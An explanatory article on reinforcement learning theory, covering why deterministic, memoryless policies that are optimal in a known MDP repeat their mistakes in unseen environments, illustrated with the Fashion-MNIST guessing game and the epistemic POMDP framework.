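# Why deterministic, memoryless optimal policies can generalise poorly when the test environment is uncertain

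## Environments, policies and the image-guessing task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that sets either the action to take or the probability of taking each action. A classical result is that when an agent knows its environment completely and sees everything in it that matters, at least one optimal policy takes one fixed action in each situation and ignores the past. Most agents lack that knowledge. They train on a limited sample of situations and then meet new ones, where a policy of this form can repeat the same mistake until time runs out.

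*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small guessing game based on image labelling. At the start of each episode, or round of play, the game draws a picture of a garment and keeps it fixed. The agent guesses one of ten labels. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again for the same picture. The right label carries no penalty and ends the episode. Episodes also end after 20 guesses, since an agent that never found the right label would otherwise play forever.

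The pictures come from the data set that *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced, which has 70,000 small greyscale images of fashion products, 7,000 in each of ten categories. Ordinary image classification differs from the game only in that the episode would end after the first guess, right or wrong.

### States, rewards and returns

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces problems of this kind to three signals passed between the agent and its environment. The state is what the agent bases its choice on, the action is the choice, and the reward is a number that defines the goal. In the guessing game, the state is the displayed image, or a terminal state after the correct label ends the episode. The actions are the ten labels, and the reward is −1 for a wrong label and 0 for the correct one.

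A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In the image-guessing task, if a picture x has true label y, naming y leads to the terminal state with reward 0, and naming any other label leads back to x with reward −1. A full specification also includes the probability of starting with each picture.

The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action alone. The chapter treats this as a demand on the state, which must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A picture of a coat meets the demand, because it remains a coat however often the agent has called it a shirt. Suppose instead that the third wrong guess cost 5 points. The picture alone would no longer do, and the designer would have to add a count of guesses to the state. (Strictly,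 the 20-guess limit already makes the count matter, since the twentieth wrong guess ends the episode. Nothing turns on it, because naming the true label is the best move at every count.)

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. An agent that makes n wrong guesses before the right one gets

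−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

for any γ below 1. Three wrong guesses at γ = 0.9 give −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. At γ = 1 the return is simply minus the number of wrong guesses, which is how the examples below count. At γ = 0 only the first guess matters, and the game collapses into ordinary classification.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discount factor, γ, as the value of time. Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, explain that if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even if the process never stops. An agent that guesses wrongly forever loses a total of 10 points at γ = 0.9, but its loss is unbounded at γ = 1 if there is no time limit.

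The return can depend on which picture is randomly selected and on random choices the policy makes, so we compare policies by their expected return, the average over both. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### What the agent sees

The guessing game is fully observed, meaning that the agent sees the whole state. Each picture has a single true label. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), an account for a wider audience, represents this as a labelling function from images to labels. The agent receives the image, so it has all the information that bears on the reward. If the screen showed only the left half of each picture, two garments with identical left halves might have different labels. The game would then be a partially observed MDP (POMDP), in which the agent gets an observation that may not identify the state.

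Every picture in the data set has one label, and the game scores guesses against that label. The function from pictures to labels therefore exists even though clothing categories overlap and a person might hesitate between a long shirt and a short coat.

Full observation means that the agent's input contains the information needed to find the answer, but the agent may still be unable to interpret it. Someone who knows no Hungarian can see everything on a page of Hungarian without understanding it. Much of what follows depends on this difference between having the answer in the input and knowing what it is.

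### Four ways to play

A deterministic policy always takes the same action on the same input, while a randomised policy draws its action from a probability distribution. Either kind can be memoryless or history-dependent. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy can use all the observations, actions and rewards so far in the episode. In practice, a history-dependent policy is often a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step.

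A policy can be deterministic or stochastic, and it can have memory or be memoryless, which makes four combinations. Suppose an agent looks at a new picture and gives "coat" a 60% chance, "shirt" 30% and "pullover" 10%. The table shows how a policy of each kind might play, and how many wrong guesses it would make on average if the garment were a coat or a shirt.

| Policy | How it plays | Wrong guesses if a coat | Wrong guesses if a shirt |
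|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | Names "coat" every time | 0 | 20 (the limit) |
| Randomised, memoryless | Draws a label afresh each time with odds 60/30/10, and may repeat a failed guess | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Deterministic, history-dependent | Names "coat", then "shirt", then "pullover" | 0 | 1 |
| Randomised, history-dependent | Draws with the same odds, but only among labels it has not yet tried | 0.48 | 0.92 |

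The policy that works down the list from "coat" to "pullover" uses process of elimination, guessing the most likely label first and, after each failure, the next most likely. Its guesses change because each failure adds to the history, but the policy is still deterministic, since the same history always produces the same guess.

A deterministic policy is a randomised policy that puts all its probability on a single action, and a memoryless policy is a history-dependent policy that does not use the history. Allowing randomisation or memory therefore never lowers the best achievable return, and may raise it, depending on the problem.

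The definitions also allow a policy that depends on both the current state and the time step. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a policy Markov if it depends only on the latest state, and stationary if it does not change over time. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) treats stationary policies as a subset of Markov policies, which are a subset of history-dependent policies. The time-dependent policy above is Markov but not stationary. Here, "memoryless" means both Markov and stationary unless the text says that the policy also depends on time.

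Ghosh and colleagues tried a time-dependent policy that uses a trained agent's guess on the first step and, if that is wrong, picks uniformly at random among all ten labels on every later step. The only extra information it uses is whether this is the first step.

In this game, an agent that knows the step number doesn't need to remember its guesses. It can play by process of elimination using a fixed list of labels for each picture ("coat" at step one, "shirt" at step two), because if the episode has reached step three, the first two labels must have been wrong. This works because the game gives so little feedback. If each wrong guess also brought a hint, such as whether the garment has sleeves, the step number would no longer give the agent all the information in the history.

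### Contexts and generalisation

The picture stays the same for a whole episode and changes only between episodes. Such a part of the situation is called the context. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the model with the example of a website and its visitors. A visitor's age, gender and device influence the response to every page and do not change during a visit. The site often cannot observe them and has to infer them from clicks. Hallak and colleagues point out that each new visit therefore brings some loss until the site has identified its visitor. In the guessing game, by contrast, the context is visible.

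Ghosh and colleagues write the state of a contextual MDP as a pair, a context c that stays constant and a sub-state s′ that may vary. In a maze, c is the layout and s′ is the agent's position. In the guessing game, s′ is only whether the episode has ended.

Contexts allow a precise definition of generalisation. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) choose some contexts for training and some for testing from the set of all contexts. The agent trains on the training contexts for a fixed number of steps, and its score is its expected return on the test contexts, with no further training. Their usual example is Procgen, a suite of video games in which a numerical seed determines each level. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels. For the guessing game, Ghosh and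 colleagues used 10,000 pictures for training and the data set's separate test pictures for testing.

In Procgen, the 200 training levels are drawn at random from the same distribution as the test levels, so an agent can do badly on new levels even though the distribution has not changed. The agent cannot train further at test time, but it can still respond to a failed guess by trying a different one, because Kirk and colleagues define the policy being sought as one that takes the whole history of the episode as input.

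Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is training return minus test return. Kirk and colleagues warn that it can mislead when used alone. For example, a policy that picks uniformly among the ten labels makes nine wrong guesses on average before the right one (if there is no time limit), on training and test pictures alike, so its gap is zero even though it performs terribly. The return on contexts the agent has not seen is what ultimately matters.

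No method can guarantee that return without some assumption about how contexts are related. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to design contextual MDPs in which generalising is impossible without strong prior knowledge of the new contexts. If someone had labelled the test pictures at random, the training pictures would not help. Real garments' labels depend on their appearance, so a good classifier labels most new pictures correctly, though it still gets some wrong.

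### Missing knowledge and chance

It matters what kind of uncertainty lies behind the agent's 60/30/10 split between "coat", "shirt" and "pullover". Uncertainty is usually called aleatoric if it comes from chance in the thing itself and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the toss of a fair coin as an example of chance, since no extra data would allow a better forecast than 50%.

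In the guessing game, the picture determines the label, so anyone who knew the labelling function would be certain of the answer. The agent's uncertainty is therefore wholly epistemic. Many labelling functions fit the training pictures perfectly but disagree about the new one, and the agent does not know which function is true. If the data set instead contained indistinguishable pictures, some labelled "shirt" and others "coat", even a person who knew the exact proportions would be unsure of the label of the next such picture. *JUCAL* (2026) counts this overlap between classes as aleatoric uncertainty.

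Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this depends on which data is meant. In its counterexample, no amount of training data gives any information about a hidden fact, but a single observation from another source reveals it. The better test is whether an oracle who knew the missing fact would still be uncertain. That test suits the guessing game well, because an agent facing a new picture can't get more training pictures but can still observe the outcomes of its own guesses.

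The agent can learn from those outcomes. In Ghosh's example, it is unsure whether the image shows a "T-shirt" or a "coat", guesses "T-shirt" and finds out that this is wrong, so it should now be more confident of "coat". With the 60/30/10 split, a wrong guess of "coat" raises the probability of "shirt" from 30% to 75% and of "pullover" from 10% to 25%. By contrast, a wrong call of heads doesn't change the odds of the next coin toss.

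An agent that has just lost a point for a wrong guess should therefore try a different label. But when Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on the game with a standard algorithm, it chose one label for each picture and, if that label was wrong, repeated it until the episode ended.

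## Why a known environment has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy

An agent that always gives the same answer to the same picture is following the kind of policy that would be optimal if it knew the game completely. The theorem behind this dates from the 1950s and 1960s and is about planning, which means finding the best policy when every transition probability and reward is already known.

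### The theorem

*Reinforcement Learning* proves in full that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1, at least one deterministic, stationary policy achieves the highest possible expected return, V(s), from every state s. No other policy can do better from any state, even if it randomises or uses the whole history.

A small example shows the idea. In state A the agent can stop, which pays 1 and ends the episode, or go on, which pays 0 and leads to state B. State B has a single action, which pays 2 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, stopping is worth 1 and going on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that stops with probability q can expect

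q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1.8 = 1.8 − 0.8q,

which is highest at q = 0. Any chance of stopping lowers the return.

The idea behind the theorem comes from Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman argued that a planner needs only a rule that gives the decision for the current state, not a whole sequence of decisions fixed in advance. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. David Blackwell later made much of the theory rigorous. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, credit him with a stronger result for finite MDPs, that a single deterministic, stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the example, going on beats stopping when 2γ > 1, so the same policy is optimal for every γ above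 0.5. The usual textbook reference is Puterman (1994), which Liotet also follows.

The number of actions has to be finite because otherwise there may be no best one. If the agent can name any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n, it can always do slightly better by naming a larger number. Furukawa reports in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws* that Blackwell proved an optimal stationary policy exists when the number of actions is finite, but proved only that there are policies within any chosen margin of the optimum when it is countably infinite.

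### Ties

The theorem guarantees that some deterministic, memoryless policy does at least as well as every history-dependent one. An optimal policy can still be random when actions tie. If γ is 0.5 in the example above, stopping and going on are both worth 1, so the agent can choose between them with any probabilities and still be optimal. People often shorten the theorem to "the optimal policy is always deterministic and memoryless", which is wrong in such cases. Ghosh and colleagues use the short version when they explain why their agent repeats itself, although they state the theorem correctly in their formal set-up.

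*The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, points out that ties between actions can be extremely common. If every action had an exact copy, an agent could alternate between an optimal action and its copy, and its policy would depend on the past but still be optimal. A tie can also occur in one of Bellman's examples, in which a fragile machine can dig in either of two gold mines. His rule compares the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss at each mine, and allows either choice when the ratios are equal. Cleynen and colleagues note that, from any given state, all optimal policies have the same value.

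Policies also tie in the guessing game. Ghosh and colleagues' trained agent, a version that guesses at random after a first mistake, and a third that uses process of elimination all did equally well on the training pictures, because they differ only in what they do after a wrong first guess. If the first guess is always right, all three are optimal, even though the second randomises and the third uses its history. So the theorem alone does not make a repeating policy inevitable, because the learning algorithm also has to select that policy over others with the same training return.

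### The proof

Write r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′. The value of taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The Bellman optimality equation is

V(s) = max Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions. In the example, V(B) is 2, Q(A, stop) is 1 and Q(A, go on) is 1.8, so V(A) is 1.8.

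The first step is to show that memory does not improve the best expected return. Suppose an agent started in s, took action a, received reward r and is now in s′. Its plan may depend on all of that. A second agent that starts in s′ could follow the same plan by pretending that s, a and r had come before. By the Markov property, both agents would then face the same probabilities for every later state and reward, so their expected returns from s′ onwards would be equal. Conversely, the first agent can ignore its past and follow any plan available to the second. The best expected return from s′ onwards is therefore V(s′), regardless of what came before.

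Blackwell examined this step in a 1964 paper, whose abstract appears in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica. In his problem, someone observes x and y and then picks an action, and the income depends only on y and the action. Blackwell asked whether there is any point in letting the choice depend on x. He showed that there is none if x and y come from a known distribution, but he also gave a formal version of the question in which there sometimes is.

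Randomness does not increase the achievable return either. Suppose a policy takes action a in state s with probability p(a). After taking a, its expected return is at most Q(s, a), so its expected return from s is at most Σ p(a) Q(s, a). This is a weighted average of the Q(s, a), so it cannot exceed max Q(s, a). A policy can get arbitrarily close to that maximum by taking the best action and then following a near-optimal plan from the next state. The optimal value of s is therefore max Q(s, a), which proves the Bellman equation.

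It remains to find a deterministic, memoryless policy that actually reaches V(s). The greedy policy does. In each state it takes an action with the highest Q(s, a), and it settles ties in any fixed way. Under this policy, the Bellman equation makes V(s₀) equal to the expected value of r₀ + γV(s₁). Applying the equation again at s₁, then at s₂ and so on gives, after n steps,

V(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿ E[V(sₙ)].

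If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. After 50 steps the last term is at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05. With more steps it shrinks towards zero, and the other term approaches the greedy policy's expected return, which therefore equals V(s₀).

The lecture notes use a different argument, based on visit counts, to show that memory is unnecessary. For a given policy and starting distribution, let ν(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The expected return is then Σ r(s, a) ν(s, a), so two policies with the same counts have the same return. For any policy, the memoryless policy that takes each action a in state s with probability proportional to ν(s, a) has the same counts.

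For example, suppose an agent in a single state has two actions, left and right, and alternates between them forever, starting with left. At γ = 0.9, its discounted count for left is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, and its count for right is about 4.74. A memoryless agent that goes left with probability 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 has the same counts. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) proved that a policy that depends only on the current state and the time can match the original policy's probability of every state and action at every step.

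### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the planner knows the one environment the agent will face, that the agent sees the full state, that the goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, and that no side constraint restricts the choice of policy. The first assumption fails when an agent meets pictures whose labels it does not know. Cleynen and colleagues note that if the second fails, some deterministic policy is still optimal, but in general it has to use the history.

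With a side constraint, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose that going on from A to B burns a litre of fuel and that the agent may burn at most half a litre per episode on average. Always going on breaks the limit, while always stopping stays within it and earns 1. Tossing a fair coin also stays within the limit and earns 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4. No deterministic policy can match that, even with memory, because the agent has nothing to remember yet at A. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives more practical cases, such as a robot that has to maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

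Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. Suppose that each move left earns a point towards one goal and each move right earns a point towards another, and that the agent needs a discounted total of at least 4 on both. Always moving left scores 10 and 0. Alternating between left and right scores 5.26 and 4.74, and so does the memoryless agent that randomises.

Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, cite two general results on problems with several goals. White (1982) showed that deterministic policies with memory can beat deterministic stationary ones. Chatterjee and colleagues (2006) proved that if all the goals share a discount factor, randomised stationary policies are enough to reach every trade-off in which no goal can gain without another losing. However, Derman and Strauch note that when constraints apply to how often the agent visits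 states and takes actions in the long run, even a randomised stationary policy may fall short of the optimum.

The remaining assumption is that only the expected total matters. Li and Czarnecki give the example of two investments. One gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, while the other gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, as does any random mixture of them, so all are optimal by the standard criterion. An investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 would still want the first.

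An agent may need memory when its goal depends on more than its average score. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either 0 or 2 points and then leads to the same state, where it chooses between a sure 1 point and a gamble that pays 3 or nothing with equal odds. The gamble is better on average, at 1.5 points, but suppose the goal is to finish with at least 3 points. An agent that already has 2 should then take the sure point, and one that has 0 should gamble. This policy succeeds 75% of the time. A policy that can't use the result of the toss succeeds only 50% of the time, whether it always takes the point, always gambles or mixes the two. Adding the running total to the state would make the theorem apply again, because success would then be an ordinary reward at the end of the episode.

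Other goals can require randomness. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers objectives that are non-linear functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, including pure exploration and imitation of an expert. If an agent enters one of two rooms per episode and the goal is to visit both equally often, a policy with no memory of earlier episodes has to choose between them at random, with equal probability. A language model's best score over k attempts is also not a plain sum of rewards.

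### When time is limited

With a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many are left. If the agent in state A has two actions left, it should go on to B and collect the 2. If it has only one, it should stop and take the 1, because it would reach B with no action left to collect the 2. The planner works backwards, finding the best last action in every state, then the best second-to-last action given those values, and so on. The resulting policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the time step. It becomes stationary if the designer adds the time left to the state, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that practitioners often do this.

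Cleynen and colleagues worked through a simplified cancer example with 50 visits. At each visit, a doctor sees the patient's condition and the level of a blood marker and decides whether to treat. Treatment and relapses add to the cost, and death adds 200. The policy they computed by working backwards treats as soon as the disease returns, at an average cost of 35.8. Treating at random costs 67.2, and never treating costs 239.8.

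### How algorithms come to produce such policies

The theorem makes the planner's search much smaller. There are infinitely many randomised policies, but with m actions and n states there are only mⁿ deterministic, stationary ones. That is still too many to try one by one, so standard methods use the Bellman equation to find a greedy policy. Value iteration starts with a guess for every Q(s, a) and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 passes remove at least 99% of it. Policy iteration computes the Q-values of the current policy, switches to the action with the highest value in each state and repeats until the policy stops changing.

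Q-learning does something similar without knowing the probabilities. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the reward and next state it has just observed. During training it usually takes some random actions so that it can discover better ones, but afterwards it takes the action with the highest estimate. Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a version in which a neural network computes the estimates. The network no longer changes after training, and a wrong guess leaves the same picture on the screen, so the network produces the same ten estimates and the same label has the highest one.

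Small errors in the estimates can lead to large losses for a greedy policy. *Reinforcement Learning* proves that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) relative to the optimum. In the guessing game, naming the true label is worth 0, and naming a wrong one and then the true one is worth −1, so errors of half a point are just enough to make the estimates for a wrong label and the true one equal. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10. If the game had no limit on guesses, an agent that repeated the wrong label forever would lose exactly this amount.

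Policy-gradient methods instead start with a randomised policy and adjust its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. In the example with states A and B, let the probability of stopping be q = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the parameter to learn. The slope of the return with respect to θ is −0.8q(1 − q), which is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so training keeps lowering q. The slope shrinks in size from 0.2 at q = 0.5 to 0.008 at q = 0.01, so the policy gets closer to deterministic without becoming fully so. If γ were 0.5, the two actions would give the same return, so the slope would be zero and training would favour neither action.

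Designers often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. If the bonus is β times the entropy of the choice (in natural logarithms), the best q in the example is 1/(1 + e^(0.8/β)). The agent stops about 17% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 0.03% at β = 0.1.

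## Why that policy repeats its mistakes in an unseen environment

The theorem assumes that the planner knows the environment. An agent facing a new picture does not know its environment, because many labelling functions fit its training data but give that picture different labels.

Suppose that before training, an agent considers 40 labelling functions equally likely. Only ten of them label every training picture correctly, so the data rule out the other 30. Each of the remaining ten now has probability 1/10. Seven of them label a certain new picture "coat", two "shirt" and one "pullover", so the agent should give these labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

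The probabilities of the survivors form the posterior over environments. Bayes' rule gives it in general as

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) P(M),

where M is a candidate environment, D is the training data and P(M) is the prior, the probability of M before training. In the example, P(D | M) is 1 for the ten functions that fit the data and 0 for the rest. Nobody could list all the functions a neural network might represent, but the principle is the same.

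The theorem holds in each of the ten surviving environments, so each has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy, which is to give the label that environment assigns. These policies conflict on the new picture, and the theorem doesn't establish what an agent should do when it can't tell which policy applies.

Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the example of an agent that identifies animals. A deterministic policy would do as well in testing as in training only if the agent had trained on every picture of every animal, from every angle and in every light. With any realistic amount of data, the agent will eventually misidentify a picture.

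The same gap exists in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions and outcomes. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a record covers only some of the possible states and actions, so the true MDP is practically impossible to identify.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues model the agent's uncertainty about its environment as a decision problem, which they call the epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one environment M is drawn at random from the posterior. The agent acts in M for the whole episode without being told which environment it is.

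Formally, the parts are as follows:

- The state is a pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state within M.
- The agent observes s but not M.
- An episode starts in (M, s₀) with probability P(M | D) times the probability that M starts in s₀.
- After action a, the state moves from (M, s) to (M, s′) with the probability that M gives to that move. M itself never changes.
- The reward is the one that M pays for action a in state s.

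The actions and the discount factor are the same as in the original problem.

In the guessing game, M is a labelling function and s is the picture on the screen. The agent sees the whole picture but not the rule that connects pictures to labels. Each M is a complete environment with a label for every picture, not a single picture or maze.

It matters a great deal that M stays fixed. Suppose a designer instead averaged the ten surviving functions into one ordinary MDP, in which the name "coat" has a fresh 70% chance of being right at every step. Repeating "coat" would be optimal in that MDP, with an expected 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 wrong guesses. In the real game the garment doesn't change between guesses, so if the first "coat" is wrong, the second will be too. The averaged model treats missing knowledge as randomness that is redrawn at every step. Ghosh and colleagues observe that this failure affects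 any MDP model built from limited data, including models that incorporate estimates of uncertainty.

The reason for building the epistemic POMDP is a simple proposition. Write J_M(π) for the expected return of policy π in environment M. If the true environment comes from the prior P(M), then the expected return of π at test time, given the training data, is

E[J_M(π) | D],

which is exactly its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The proof takes little more than the definitions. An episode of the POMDP draws M from the posterior and then runs π in M, so its expected return is the posterior average of J_M(π). If the prior is right, the posterior gives the correct probability that each candidate is the true environment, so the expected test return is the same average.

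For the new picture, a policy that always names "coat" has an expected return of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−20) = −6. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected test return given what the agent knows.

The proposition is about averages. If the new garment is a coat, the policy that always names "coat" makes no mistakes and no other policy can beat it, but the agent can't know in advance that it is a coat. The proposition also depends on the prior. If only half of the pictures the agent considers 70% likely to be coats are coats, the same policy will average −10 on them, not the −6 that the POMDP predicts.

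The epistemic POMDP draws a new environment for every episode, whereas a real test has one true environment that stays the same throughout. This doesn't change the expected return of an agent that keeps no memory of earlier episodes, because the average over the posterior is the same either way. It would matter for an agent that used what it learned in one test episode during the next, but the test here scores each episode separately.

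### Bayes-adaptive MDPs and meta-reinforcement learning

The idea of treating an unknown environment as a hidden part of the state is older than the name "epistemic POMDP". Jeong and colleagues class the epistemic POMDP as an instance of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and cite Duff's 2002 work for that framework. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the state of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, known as a hyper-state, as the ordinary state combined with the agent's current belief about which environment it is in.

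In the guessing game, the first hyper-state is the picture together with the beliefs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After a failed guess of "coat", the hyper-state is the same picture with beliefs 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Because the hyper-state has changed, an agent that acts on hyper-states can change its guess even if it follows a fixed rule.

The classical theorem applies to the hyper-state, not to the picture alone, because the hyper-state contains everything that matters for the future. Some optimal policy therefore takes one fixed action in each hyper-state. That policy looks history-dependent to someone who sees only the pictures, because the belief summarises past guesses and their outcomes.

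Ghosh and colleagues explain that most earlier Bayesian work concerns an agent that keeps learning in one environment, where early exploration can improve performance over a long period. Their own agent is scored on a single test episode, so they prefer policies that quickly use what the agent knows to methods such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment from its posterior, acts as if that environment were real, and updates its beliefs from new evidence.

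Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly, uses the same mathematics. In *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the hidden state includes the identity of the current MDP, which stays fixed until a new task begins. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) notes that researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning call this kind of POMDP a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

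The two settings differ in where the distribution over environments comes from. In the set-up of *VariBAD* (2019), a meta-learning method, the designer repeatedly samples real tasks during training, such as reaching different goal positions, so the agent can practise finding out which task it faces. The guessing game has only one true labelling function. The other functions are only possibilities that the agent can't rule out, so ordinary training never puts it in an environment where its best guess about a familiar picture is wrong.

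*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses the term "epistemic POMDP" more broadly, applying it to agents that can't see the context at all. In one of its cases, the same action has opposite effects in two contexts, so a memoryless policy that can't tell them apart must do badly in at least one. An extra sensor could solve that problem by revealing the context, but it would not help in the guessing game, where the screen already shows the whole image.

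### The repetition trap

A failed action often leaves the agent in the same state. If a deterministic, memoryless policy takes action a in state s and the agent remains in s, the policy must take a again. The failure gave the agent information, but the policy cannot use it.

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a whole maze from above, including the goal and its own position. An agent that understood every maze would follow the shortest path. In a new maze, the trained agent may mistake a wall for an opening and walk into it. Its position and therefore its view stay the same, so it walks into the wall again.

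The loop can also be longer. Suppose the agent wrongly steps left from one square, and its policy at the next square is to step right. It will go back and forth between the two squares. If the outcome of every action is deterministic, an agent with a deterministic, memoryless policy that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same path for the rest of the episode, because each state determines the action, and the state and action together determine the next state. In such an environment with n non-terminal states, the agent either finishes within n steps or never finishes.

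Chance in the environment can break such a loop. If the floor is slippery and one step in 20 carries the agent sideways, it will get away from the wall after 20 attempts on average, though it may later come back. Without such chance events, the agent needs to choose some of its actions at random or keep some record of what it has tried.

When the fixed guess is wrong, the agent makes more errors the more attempts it gets. If the agent believes the garment is a coat with probability 0.7, a shirt with probability 0.2 and a pullover with probability 0.1, always guessing "coat" is wrong 30% of the time, and then all 20 guesses are wrong. The average is 0.3 × 20 = 6 errors. Process of elimination makes no errors if the garment is a coat, one if it is a shirt and two if it is a pullover, for an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

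With a single guess, as in ordinary classification, both policies would choose "coat" and average 0.3 errors. Each extra guess adds 0.3 errors to the fixed policy's average, so with a limit of 100 guesses it would average 30 errors, while process of elimination would still average 0.4.

Rahme remarks that even an agent that guesses completely at random will eventually find the right label, while a deterministic one with the wrong answer never will. Random guessing doesn't necessarily score better, though. Over 20 guesses, an agent that picks uniformly among all ten labels from the start averages about 7.9 errors, compared with 6 for the fixed policy. It would make fewer errors than the fixed policy only if the fixed guess were right less than about 60% of the time. Over 100 guesses, uniform guessing averages 9 errors, compared with 30 for the fixed policy.

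### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much repetition hurt their DQN agent on the test pictures. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which the researchers filled in advance with every label tried on each of the 10,000 training pictures, 100,000 transitions in all. The agent thus had data on the penalty for every wrong answer, so poor exploration did not cause its test results.

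They compared it with the two variants already described. The table also lists the penalty for a wrong first guess, which follows from the rules of the game.

| Agent | What it does after an error | Total errors if the first guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Repeats the same label | 20 |
| Random after the first error | Picks uniformly among all ten labels at every later step | 8.8 on average |
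| Process of elimination | Names the most likely label it has not yet tried | Between 1 and 9 |

The three agents tied in training, but in the paper's figure, DQN's curve on the test pictures lies below the other two.

The comparison with the random variant is the cleanest because both agents make the same first guess and differ only after an error. Based on the figures in the table, switching to random guesses removes about 56% of the expected errors, however accurate the first guess is. The reduction is this large even though one in ten of the variant's later guesses repeats the label that has just failed.

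The process-of-elimination agent is a less controlled comparison because it ranks the labels with a separate classifier, trained on the same pictures with the same network design. Part of any gap between it and DQN could therefore come from different first guesses.

A better image classifier would make fewer wrong first guesses, but DQN would still lose 20 points for each one. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on policies that cope well when a network fails to generalise, as well as on networks that fail less often.

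The size of the benefit also depends on the 20-guess limit. With a limit of five, a wrong first guess would make the repeating agent lose 5 points and the random variant about 4.1. The experiment shows a real weakness of the repeating policy, but its severity in other tasks depends on how long an agent can remain stuck and the penalty for each failed attempt.

### When the likeliest environment is a bad guide

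A policy that is optimal for one environment can also perform poorly for reasons other than repeating its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a deterministic, memoryless policy can be almost certain to be optimal and still have a lower expected return than choosing actions at random.

Their proof uses two possible environments, A and B, with the same two actions. "Stay" pays 0 in both. "Switch" pays 1 in A but costs c in B. Let the probability of B be 0.01 and let c be 199. The policy that always switches is optimal in A, so it has a 99% chance of being the optimal policy. Its average reward per step, however, is

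0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1.

| Policy | Reward per step in A | Reward per step in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 1 | −199 | −1 |
| Choose at random with equal odds | 0.5 | −99.5 | −0.5 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

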